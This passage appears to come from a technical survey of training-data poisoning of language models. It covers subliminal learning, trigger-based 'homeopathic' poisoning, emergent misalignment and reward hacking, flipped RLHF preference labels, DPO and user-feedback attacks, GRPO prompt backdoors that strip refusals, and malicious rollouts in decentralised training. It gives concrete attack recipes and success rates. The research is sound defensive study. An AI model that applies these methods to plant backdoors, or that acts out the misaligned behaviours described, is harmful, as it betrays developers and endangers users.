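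*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for a skill, counting letters. A Qwen teacher that had learned to do this with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to general instructions, and students with the same base model improved by 16.8 points after training on those answers. A Nemotron student reached 9.5% accuracy after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an untrained teacher's answers. Direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

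Sharing a base model isn't always enough for a student to pick up the teacher's trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), two Llama 3 students hardly changed, although the data carried enough signal for the researchers to recover an approximation of the teacher's instruction. The attacker also has limited control over which traits the student picks up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can drift towards related traits as well as the teacher's own.

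To use subliminal learning, an attacker therefore has to know which base model the developer will fine-tune and has to run a copy of it to produce the data. This is easy if the developer uses a popular open model and hard if the model is secret.

### Homeopathic learning

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, November 2026) found cases where the poison does nothing until the developer adds clean data, which one would expect to dilute the poison or, at most, leave it as strong as before.

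Their main experiment combines subliminal learning with a trigger. The teacher is Qwen3-8B, instructed to reply only in German. It continues number lists for a user called Michael, and a filter removes any reply that isn't purely a list of numbers. The clean examples are lists the same model wrote without the instruction, for users with a different name or no name. Students start from the same model and, after training, answer ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story.

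Clarke and colleagues found that a student model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained the name Michael and never otherwise. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave a rate of 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone gave at most 4.0%, so adding more poison wasn't enough either. With the total held at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and was zero at the lowest and highest proportions of poisoned data.

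The name is essential. Clarke and colleagues removed it from all the examples in nine versions of the experiment, and German disappeared in every one, including versions where its rate had exceeded 90%. The clean data must also resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the rate returned to 0%.

#### A regression model

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the poisoned data alone can't show which of them goes with German. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ be the part of the trait that the student attributes to the task and $b_{\text{trig}}$ the part it attributes to the trigger. If the trait has strength 1 in the poisoned data and we ignore random noise, the student minimises

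$$n_p(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term is the error on the $n_p$ poisoned examples. The second is the error on the $n_c$ clean examples, which contain the task without the trait. $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms penalise movement away from the original model. The task fills most of the prompt and all of the reply, while the name is a single word. Tying German to the task therefore takes a smaller change to the model than tying it to the name, which makes $a$ much smaller than $c$.

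Setting the slopes to zero gives

$$n_p(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}) = (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}}$$

and solving for the trigger's part gives

$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

If $a = 1$ and $c = 10$, then with 20 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the denominator is $1 + 0.5 + 10 = 11.5$, so the trigger's part is 0.09. Adding 99 clean examples of the same task reduces the last term from 10 to 0.1, which raises the trigger's part to $1/1.6$, or 0.63.

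| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 9, same task | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 99, same task | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 99, unrelated | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 99, same task | 0.02 | 0.16 |

A request for a short story contains no number task, so only the last column affects the answer. In the first row, the student has learned most of the trait but tied it to number lists, where there is nothing to write in German. Training on clean lists penalizes that association, because they are number lists without the trait, so the student ties German to the name instead. Some minimum amount of poison is still necessary, as the last row shows. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones.

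Measurements of the students' activations partly support this. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which an instruction to speak German moves the model's activations. In a student trained only on poison, prompts with the name moved the activations only 100 units in this direction, and prompts without it moved them 51. In a student trained on the mixture, prompts with the name moved them 600 units in this direction, while prompts without it moved them in a largely unrelated one.

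The regression reproduces the shapes of the curves but doesn't account for several results. Gemma-3-4b learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists without clean data, although the regression implies that poison alone should never work. With only 500 poisoned lists, the rate fell again once clean data had diluted them to less than one per average training batch, whereas the regression implies that more clean data always raises the rate. The regression also leaves out the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. With plain gradient descent instead of the usual AdamW, the Gemma student never learned to answer in German.

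The German results are also evidence on whether subliminal learning is a by-product of adapters, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* claims. Gemma students still learned to answer Michael in German when Clarke and colleagues updated every parameter instead of using adapters, which counts against the claim. But six of the nine students trained this way later lost the behaviour completely, while none of the nine trained with adapters did.

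Clean data usually does weaken subliminal learning when there is no trigger. Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Clarke and colleagues cite, nearly eliminated the transfer by taking a quarter of the data from a teacher without the trait. The two findings are compatible because, when nothing distinguishes the poisoned prompts, the clean examples contradict the poison and the student has no other feature to associate the trait with.

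Homeopathic learning also occurs without a teacher. For an image classifier, Clarke and colleagues marked 500 training pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and labelled them 7. The patch then made the classifier classify other digits as 7 in 9.8% of cases. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Testing a set of examples by itself therefore does not always show whether it is harmless.

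### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of data can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues named the harmful form of this "emergent misalignment", in which a model learns one bad habit and then gives hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. Unlike subliminal learning, emergent misalignment doesn't require a teacher that shares the student's base model, because the training responses themselves demonstrate the habit.

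Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and then asked it general questions. Another language model judged 54.0% of the answers to be coherent and misaligned, compared with 4.8% for the original model. Someone who read the training data would see that the advice was bad, but might expect the model only to give bad financial advice.

The narrow data can also be harmless in itself. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with names that have gone out of use since the 1830s, and it began to respond on other subjects like someone from the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in open models until Clarke and colleagues added a trigger and clean data. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 600 archaic names, each in reply to a user called Michael, at most 10.0% of its answers to Michael sounded 19th-century. When they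 added 20,000 modern names in reply to other users, the figure rose to 71.9%. The judge was lenient, so the rise is more reliable than the exact rates. Both the archaic and the modern names came from Audubon's *Birds of America*, and no single example would look poisoned.

The most worrying example from Clarke and colleagues involves inoculation prompting, a precaution some developers take when they have to train on bad behaviour. These developers attach an instruction that openly asks for the behaviour, so that the model will associate it with the instruction and behave well otherwise. Clarke and colleagues applied this to reward hacking, using small tasks where the assistant satisfies the grading rule without doing the job properly. A student trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions when the instruction was present, little more than the original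 model's 4.3%. When the inoculated examples were a fifth of the data and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7% with the instruction present, but stayed near 4.5% under an ordinary instruction.

These are peak rates during training on one small model, and 15.7% is far below the rate the financial advice produced. Still, the developer's own safety measure had become a trigger for misaligned answers. A similar instruction that didn't mention reward hacking produced them 9.5% of the time.

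The bad financial advice caused misalignment without clean data, and Clarke and colleagues found no case in which clean examples were necessary. But clean data could help limit the misalignment mostly to questions with a particular label. When the researchers put a made-up deployment label on the 6,000 bad examples and added 30,000 general examples without it, the model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of questions with the label and at most 3.6% of those without.

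## Poisoning preference data, user feedback and verifiable-reward tasks

In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker who poisons the data writes the response that the model learns to give. Reinforcement learning usually prevents this, because the model generates its own responses and training only makes some of them more probable than others. An attacker can still influence which responses become more probable through the preference labels that train a reward model, the ratings that users give in a live product, and the prompts and checkers of tasks that a program scores. In most of these attacks, the model has to produce the behaviour the attacker wants at least sometimes before training can reinforce it, and this requirement explains a good deal about which attacks work.

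### From a flipped label to a changed model

Suppose a contractor who ranks responses wants the finished model to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret word appears. The contractor writes a harmful request, adds the word at the end, and marks the more harmful of the model's two responses as better.

The flipped label first changes the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores a refusal 2 points above a harmful response. The predicted probability of the recorded choice is then 0.88 if the label is honest (a loss of 0.13) and 0.12 if it is flipped (a loss of 2.13). The size of the training step is proportional to one minus that probability, so a flipped label moves the scores about seven times as far as an honest one. Honest labels on prompts without the secret word push the scores back. The reward model can fit both sets of labels by scoring harmful responses higher only when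 the word is present.

The language model changes later, when PPO trains it against these scores on prompts that sometimes contain the secret word. When the model complies with a prompt containing the word, the poisoned reward model gives the response a high score, and PPO makes compliance more probable. This has no effect if the model always refuses, because PPO then has no compliant responses to reinforce.

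Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured both steps in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two responses. They added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels in a random share of the comparisons. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter models. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer response higher.

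| Share of comparisons poisoned | Reward model accuracy without the trigger | Reward model accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor in the language model after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, and stronger |

Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons, about 210, cut the reward model's accuracy with the trigger to 42.5%, which is below chance. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have seen no change. Yet when 4% of the comparisons were poisoned and the reward model was wrong on about 70% of the triggered pairs, the language model trained against it still behaved safely. Backdooring the language model took about 2,100 flipped comparisons, ten times the number that pushed the reward model below chance. Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" and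 doubt that a real attacker could control so much of the data.

Their account of PPO fits the results better than their suggestion that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest annotators disagree so often. That suggestion explains little here, because the attack corrupted the reward model easily and failed at the next step. In their account, more poisoned comparisons make the reward model more confident in its wrong scores. They also put more triggered prompts into PPO, which gives the language model more chances to produce a harmful response and be rewarded for it. Consistent with this, a second pass of PPO was enough to create a backdoor when only 3% of the data was poisoned, although it was weaker than the one at 5%. An attack confined to a single subject, murder, also worked at 3% but barely extended to other harmful subjects.

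Once learned, the backdoor worked on requests and topics that the training data had not covered. When Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned models on the same poisoned data by SFT alone, the backdoor was easier to plant but did not generalise in this way.

The 5% figure comes from one pipeline, and some of its features helped the attacker. Nobody checked the labels, the same annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the responses, and PPO reused the prompts from the reward model's training set. If a developer used new prompts for PPO, none would contain the trigger, so the language model would not learn to respond to it. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because Rando and Tramèr altered an existing dataset, whereas a real contractor might write prompts to suit the target model.

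### Longer answers and favourable mentions

An attacker can do better than flipping labels at random. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer, which raises costs because providers usually charge by the token. Their attacker can only reverse existing preference labels. The method takes the pairs in which the annotator rejected the longer response and discards those where a reversal would most disturb the reward model's judgement of safety. Of the rest, it reverses the pairs with the greatest difference in length.

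Wang and colleagues reversed a carefully selected 5% of the preference labels in a safety dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO. The average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. When they instead picked at random among pairs whose longer response had been rejected, it grew only to 74. The selective attack also damaged safety less, with harmful answers rising from 7.4% for the clean model to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% after the random attack.

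Another version of the attack used questions that begin with "How" as the trigger. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 70.2% of those questions and to 54.4% of the others. Two equally wordy models would score about 50%, so the effect was fairly specific to the trigger but unreliable.

This method requires more access than the description of a dishonest annotator suggests. Choosing the best 5% of pairs means scoring the whole dataset with a clean reward model, whereas an annotator normally sees only part of it. Someone who publishes a preference dataset would be better placed to do it.

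In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds preference pairs to a public dataset and writes the responses. The attacker's aim was to make a model mention a chosen company, group or organisation with a chosen sentiment, on any subject and without a trigger. To promote a target, for example, some of the added pairs had a preferred response that mentioned it favourably and a rejected response that either left it out or mentioned it unfavourably. PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote the mentions into existing good answers, so the poisoned text closely resembled the clean text.

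The researchers added 3,500 poisoned pairs to 349,000 comparisons from Reddit, and 2,000 to 44,000 comparisons from Anthropic. They also added the poisoned responses to the supervised fine-tuning data. For reinforcement learning, they used best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. The language model generates 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the chosen responses. They ran three rounds of this with an 11-billion-parameter model.

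Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six targets, two sentiments and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept rising and, after the last round, appeared in the top-ranked responses to at least 10% of test prompts. Eighteen attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks with positive sentiment, at least 95% of the top-ranked responses contained the favourable mention. Negative sentiment was much harder to instil, and five of those attacks ended with the unfavourable mention in 3% or less of the top-ranked responses.

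Some of these successful attacks would be useless in practice. If a model praised a soft drink in nearly every answer, whatever the question, the first person to test it would notice. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest that an attacker would want the model to mention the product only on certain prompts.

In their experiments, every attack succeeded when more than 5.3% of the model's samples already contained the wanted mention before reinforcement learning began. At that rate, a batch of 32 samples has about an 82% chance of containing at least one, so the reward model usually has one to select. The reward model also had to be strongly poisoned. With one exception, the attack failed unless the reward model scored poisoned responses above the original good ones in at least 82.8% of pairs. A clean reward model ranking the same samples seldom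 chose the poisoned ones until they were in the majority.

### Preference attacks without a reward model

DPO removes the step where Rando and Tramèr's smaller attacks failed. The preference pair already contains the harmful response, so training can make that response more probable without the model having to generate it first.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that DPO is indeed easier to poison than PPO. In 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, they elicited harmful behaviour with DPO after poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. They put the minimum for backdoors in PPO-based training at 4%, close to Rando and Tramèr's 5%. DPO's greater vulnerability would be expected from how the two algorithms work. The size of the gap is less certain because thresholds depend on the details of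 training; Rando and Tramèr's second pass, for example, succeeded at 3%.

Without a reward model, attackers can also use subtler triggers. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked a pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, which they call RLHF although it contains no reinforcement learning. Their backdoor is meant to produce harmful answers to angry, violent requests. The attacker never has to prompt the finished model, because an angry user who asks for help hurting someone sets off the backdoor unknowingly, in a situation where a refusal is especially important.

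A fixed phrase would rarely turn up in such a request, so the model has to respond to anger in general. Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write more than 5,000 angry sentences on subjects such as work, sport, politics and family. Three people checked a tenth of the training sentences and judged that about 97% of those expressed anger. The researchers then grouped sentences with similar internal representations and used the most typical sentence from each group in the poisoned pairs. They measured a separate success rate on 560 other sentences kept for testing, because a model that had only memorised the training triggers would score well on the ordinary measure. They report that their method generalised to unseen triggers significantly better than attacks built on fixed phrases.

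### Upvotes and downvotes

A user of a chat product has less control than an annotator, because the user can prompt the model and rate its replies but cannot see or edit the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts and ratings are enough to teach a model something false. Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the reply when the model gives the false one. The model therefore generates the reply used for training, but the attacker supplies its wording.

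The random choice gets the model to produce the wanted text, which it must do before anyone can upvote it. It also leaves room for upvotes to make the text more likely, which they could do little to achieve if the model always produced it. GPT-5 included the false statement in 43% of replies, Qwen 2.5 7B in 47%, and Zephyr 7B, the model in the main experiments, in 68%.

Ratings of single replies don't form pairs, so Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr mainly with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO. With $g(y)$ for the gain of a response, as in DPO, the loss is

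$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,f)\sim D}\left[1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[g(y) - z]\big)\right]$$

where $f$ is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and $z$ is the average gain over the model's own responses to the prompt. An upvoted reply lowers the loss by gaining more than that average, and a downvoted reply lowers it by gaining less.

The standard training set had 2,000 simulated ratings, 10% of them poisoned. Hillel and colleagues asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal called a wag. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a Wag?" in the prompts. For invented financial news, the rate of false choices rose from 34% to 80.7%. In 53% of choices about code, the model preferred a version that skips a security check.

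A model guessing between two options would pick the attacker's answer about half the time, so 51% and 53% don't show that it had adopted that answer. Open-ended questions are a better test. When asked what a wag is, or about the financial news, the model went back to its original answers in every set-up with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code, by contrast, appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues infer that it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to override what it knows with a new fact.

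The training algorithm can teach a model new facts. When the researchers put the plain question and the false answer directly into the ratings data with an upvote, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. An ordinary user cannot do this, because the model gives the false answer only after a contrived prompt, and what it learns from that prompt mostly doesn't carry over to other prompts.

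Hillel and colleagues describe their DPO results as comparable to those with KTO, but the DPO numbers are much lower, at 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open-ended answers. These results are consistent with the finding by Pathmanathan and colleagues that DPO is easy to poison, because the attacker in that study tampers with the preference data itself, while a user has to rely on the model applying what it learned from one kind of prompt to another.

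*LLM Hypnosis* claims in its abstract that a single user can change a model's behaviour for everyone, but its experiments support a narrower claim because they used simulated ratings and small open models. A commercial provider might also filter or reweight its feedback in ways that outsiders cannot see. However, a single user could plausibly supply 200 ratings, and the insecure-code attack needed no more than that in a training set of 2,000.

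### Tasks with automatically checked answers

An attacker who controls only the prompts in RLVR can exploit the way GRPO compares the rollouts in a group, even though there are no labels or ratings to corrupt.

Suppose one of eight rollouts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} = 0.331$$

so the successful rollout has an advantage of $(1 - 0.125)/0.331$, or 2.65, and each of the others has an advantage of $-0.125/0.331$, or −0.38. The single success pulls the model towards itself seven times as hard as any one failure pushes it away. The last column of the table adds up the positive advantages and divides by eight, which measures how strongly the whole group reinforces the rewarded behaviour.

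| Rollouts that earn the reward | Advantage of each rewarded rollout | Advantage of each other rollout | Total reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | None to reinforce | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | No others | 0 |

If no rollout earns the reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt. A behaviour that appears in 9% of rollouts will appear at least once in about 53% of groups of eight rollouts. At 1% it appears in 8% of groups, and at 0.1% in fewer than one group in a hundred. An attack on GRPO therefore needs a behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Safety training leaves many such behaviours in place, because it makes harmful answers rare without eliminating them.

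Guo and colleagues used this to plant a backdoor that turns off a model's refusals. Each of their poisoned prompts combines an ordinary problem, such as a maths question, with a harmful request and a trigger. The prompt links the two tasks so that a model that refuses the request also fails to answer the problem. The verifier checks only the answer, so a rollout that complies and solves the problem earns the reward, while a refusal earns nothing. The verifier is working as intended, but GRPO raises the probability of the whole rollout, including the part that complies with the harmful request.

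They added 200 such prompts to training sets of 8,000 maths, 13,000 science or 10,000 programming problems. The abstract gives the poisoned share as less than 2% of the data, which is correct on average, but it was 2.4% in the maths set. The table shows the share of harmful requests containing the trigger that produced a harmful answer, before and after training on each mixture.

| Model | Before training | Maths | Science | Code |
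|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Average | 13.9% | 70.9% | 66.8% | 69.3% |

The abstract also gives 73% as the average degradation in safety caused by the trigger, and the body of the paper repeats the figure as a rise in harmful responses, but neither description matches these results. The 15 success rates after training average 69.0%, which is 55 points above the average before training. Safe responses fall from 86.1% to 31.0%, a proportional drop of 64%, so that doesn't match the claim either. The attack is powerful by any of these measures, but 55 points is the better summary of the table.

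The poison was hard to notice in ordinary use. After training on the maths mixture, Llama3-8B scored 38.1 on the task, compared with 37.9 after training on clean maths problems. Its safety score without the trigger fell from 27.6 to 22.1, but training on the clean problems also lowered it, to 22.6.

The attack by Guo and colleagues does not require knowing which model the developer will train. They tried candidate prompts on a set of Llama 3 models and kept those that sometimes led to a response that both complied and solved the problem. From these they chose the prompts whose results varied most between attempts. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation within a group equals the total reinforcement in the earlier table, so this selects the prompts from which GRPO will learn most. Because the prompts were chosen using Llama 3 models, the most striking result, on Llama3-8B, comes from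 a family the attacker had already tested. The Qwen and Mistral results are better evidence that the attack works on models the attacker has never tried.

Guo and colleagues measured each filter's effect by removing it. On three collections of harmful requests, the full method had success rates of 59.0%, 64.5% and 72.0%. Without the selection for varied results, the rates were 42.6%, 47.8% and 53.5%. Without the check that the prompts had ever produced the behaviour, the rates fell to 9.3%, 32.8% and 25.8%, not far above the untouched model's rates without the trigger. This directly supports the arithmetic, because training cannot reinforce a behaviour that the prompts don't elicit.

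The trigger is also a weak jailbreak. When it was added to requests, an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 18.0%, 31.0% and 21.4% of the requests in the same three collections. The prompt therefore accounts for part of the poisoned model's higher rates, though most of the difference between the two models comes from their parameters.

Guo and colleagues compared RLVR with other ways of planting the same backdoor in Qwen2.5-3B. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) achieved with 50 examples about what RLVR did with 200. But on tests of harmful tool use and harmful code, which the poisoned data did not resemble, the RLVR backdoor succeeded 81.9% of the time and the SFT backdoor at most 38.9%. RLHF was the least effective of the three. RLVR's advantage over SFT on tests unlike the poisoned data agrees with Rando and Tramèr's finding that reinforcement learning generalises a backdoor more widely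 than SFT does.

After the maths attack, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 84.2% of triggered requests, up from 22.5%. The rate was slightly higher when the model reasoned for longer, so extended reasoning gave no protection. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs long instructions as a trigger, which a filter could look for, and that so far it can only remove refusals.

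### Whether GRPO is robust to poisoning

Sanderson and colleagues, whose own experiments combine poison from several training stages, describe GRPO as "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction" because it uses no external preference labels that an attacker could flip. Guo and colleagues poisoned GRPO with 200 malicious prompts, which is compatible with that claim because their attack doesn't depend on false preference labels.

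Someone has to write the prompts and reference answers used in alignment training, and developers often take them from public datasets, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. An attacker could poison those datasets, so Sanderson and colleagues go too far when they add that an attacker who wants to corrupt alignment training has no "injection surface".

GRPO can also involve preference labels, because it turns scores into updates and those scores can come from any source. Ettinger and colleagues used it with a language model that judged chat responses. If a developer instead used a reward model trained on human preferences, a flipped label could affect the language model in the same way as in RLHF. The robustness that Sanderson and colleagues describe comes from the verifiable reward, so it applies only when the reward is verifiable.

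A dishonest supplier could also tamper with the answer key or the program that checks the answers. A wrong key would change the model only if some rollouts already contained the wrong answer, so the supplier would need to use a common mistake rather than an arbitrary number. Guo and colleagues did not alter the checker, so their results don't measure how well this kind of tampering would work.

A supplier of agent tasks has more ways to poison training, because the environment provides both the text that the agent reads and the result that determines its reward. The attack by Boisvert and colleagues used such an environment only to contaminate fine-tuning data and did not corrupt a reward.

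### Rollouts from other people's computers

In the attacks on GRPO described so far, the model writes its own rollouts, a protection that decentralised training removes. Several projects have begun to divide rollout generation among separate participants, which is easy because their computers only have to exchange short pieces of text. Each participant contributes responses, scores everyone's responses with the same checker, and updates its own copy of the model.

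*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that a dishonest participant in such a system can take a correct solution, add something unwanted that the checker ignores, and submit the result as a rollout. GRPO gives each rollout a single advantage, which applies to every token in it, so the unwanted part gains probability along with the correct answer.

For a rewarded rollout, GRPO minimises the SFT loss multiplied by the advantage. The attacker can again write the response that the model learns, and the behaviour no longer has to appear in the model's own samples first.

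Blagoev and colleagues ran most of their experiments with four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one of them malicious, and repeated each attack on 3-billion-parameter models. They tried four kinds of unwanted content and measured the effect on the honest copies:

- **An irrelevant phrase.** Almost all of the honest models' maths solutions contained it within about 40 training steps.
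- **False arithmetic.** The attacker altered solutions so that two and two made five. The honest models picked up the error in around 90% of cases.
- **An outside code library.** The honest models imported a library of the attacker's choice in just over half of their programs. Many of the other problems could be solved without any of its functions.
- **Needless length.** The honest models' responses more than doubled in length, which would make the finished model more expensive to run.

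The library is the most dangerous of these because its owner could keep it harmless throughout training and add malicious code only after developers had deployed the model.

The number of dishonest participants an attack needs depends on how the participants divide the work. In one arrangement, every participant contributes a few responses to each prompt, so the attacker controls only part of each group. The attack failed there when the share of malicious participants was very low. In the other, each participant chooses prompts and supplies the whole group of responses. The false arithmetic attack worked almost as well there with a much smaller share of malicious participants, because the attacker decides what the poisoned responses are compared with. Blagoev and colleagues calculate that poison is most effective when it makes up half of a group, which matches the peak in the table of GRPO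 advantages. An attacker who controls the whole group can fill the other half with worthless responses.

These experiments used small models. Blagoev and colleagues know of only a few decentralised systems, all run as tests by their operators. Sanderson and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from their analysis because they assume one trusted organisation runs all the training. That assumption still holds for most large models, but a developer who accepts rollouts from strangers can't rely on it.

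Keeping the reference answers secret would not prevent these attacks. Blagoev and colleagues repeated two of the attacks without giving the malicious participant the answers. The participant generated several solutions to each problem, treated the most common answer as correct, and built the poisoned response around it. The attacks worked about as well as before.

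## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Most studies of poisoning report a poison rate. Rando and Tramèr, for example, found that an RLHF backdoor required poisoning 5% of the comparisons. A rate describes a single experiment well enough, but it also implies that an attack needs a fixed share of the data. If so, poisoning a dataset ten times as large takes ten times as many poisoned examples, and the largest models are the safest. If an attack instead needs a fixed number of examples, a larger dataset gives no protection and may even help the attacker by offering more places to plant them.

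Researchers typically assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning that share. But Souly and colleagues point out that Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of data, whereas developers normally use more data for larger models. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters would then need 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

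An attacker might control that much through a single popular source. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That share would shrink as developers added other text, so under the older assumption that an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data, larger datasets would be harder to poison.

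### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They trained every size on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They ran each combination three times.

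Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. This behaviour does little harm, but researchers can measure it in a base model. They can't measure a backdoor that removes refusals there, because a base model has not yet learned to refuse. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

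With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The experiments tested no number in between, so the threshold for this behaviour could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the smallest model normally trained on, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, the largest model would have required about 600 times as many poisoned tokens.

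Model size and dataset size grew together in this comparison, so extra clean data might have weakened the backdoor while larger models learned it from fewer examples, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the data help to separate these effects because they vary the clean data while keeping model size fixed. This fourfold change made little difference, which suggests that extra clean data does little to weaken the backdoor, at least over that range.

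A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. Souly and colleagues resumed training from the halfway point and planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But packing many poisoned examples into the same batch (the group of examples behind one parameter update) made each example less effective. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and packing reduces how many it gets.

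An attacker may have to publish many more than 250 web pages to get 250 documents into a training set. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept about 3.8% of the documents they started with. If poisoned pages survived filtering at that average rate, an attacker would have to publish about 6,500, and pages of gibberish would probably survive at a lower rate.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

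In supervised fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful question without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The rest of the data was ordinary instructions. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack's success rate.

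They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which $k$ is the poison count and $n$ the size of the dataset:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Solving it for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{\ln \ln n - \ln \ln (0.86/\text{ASR})}{0.151}$$

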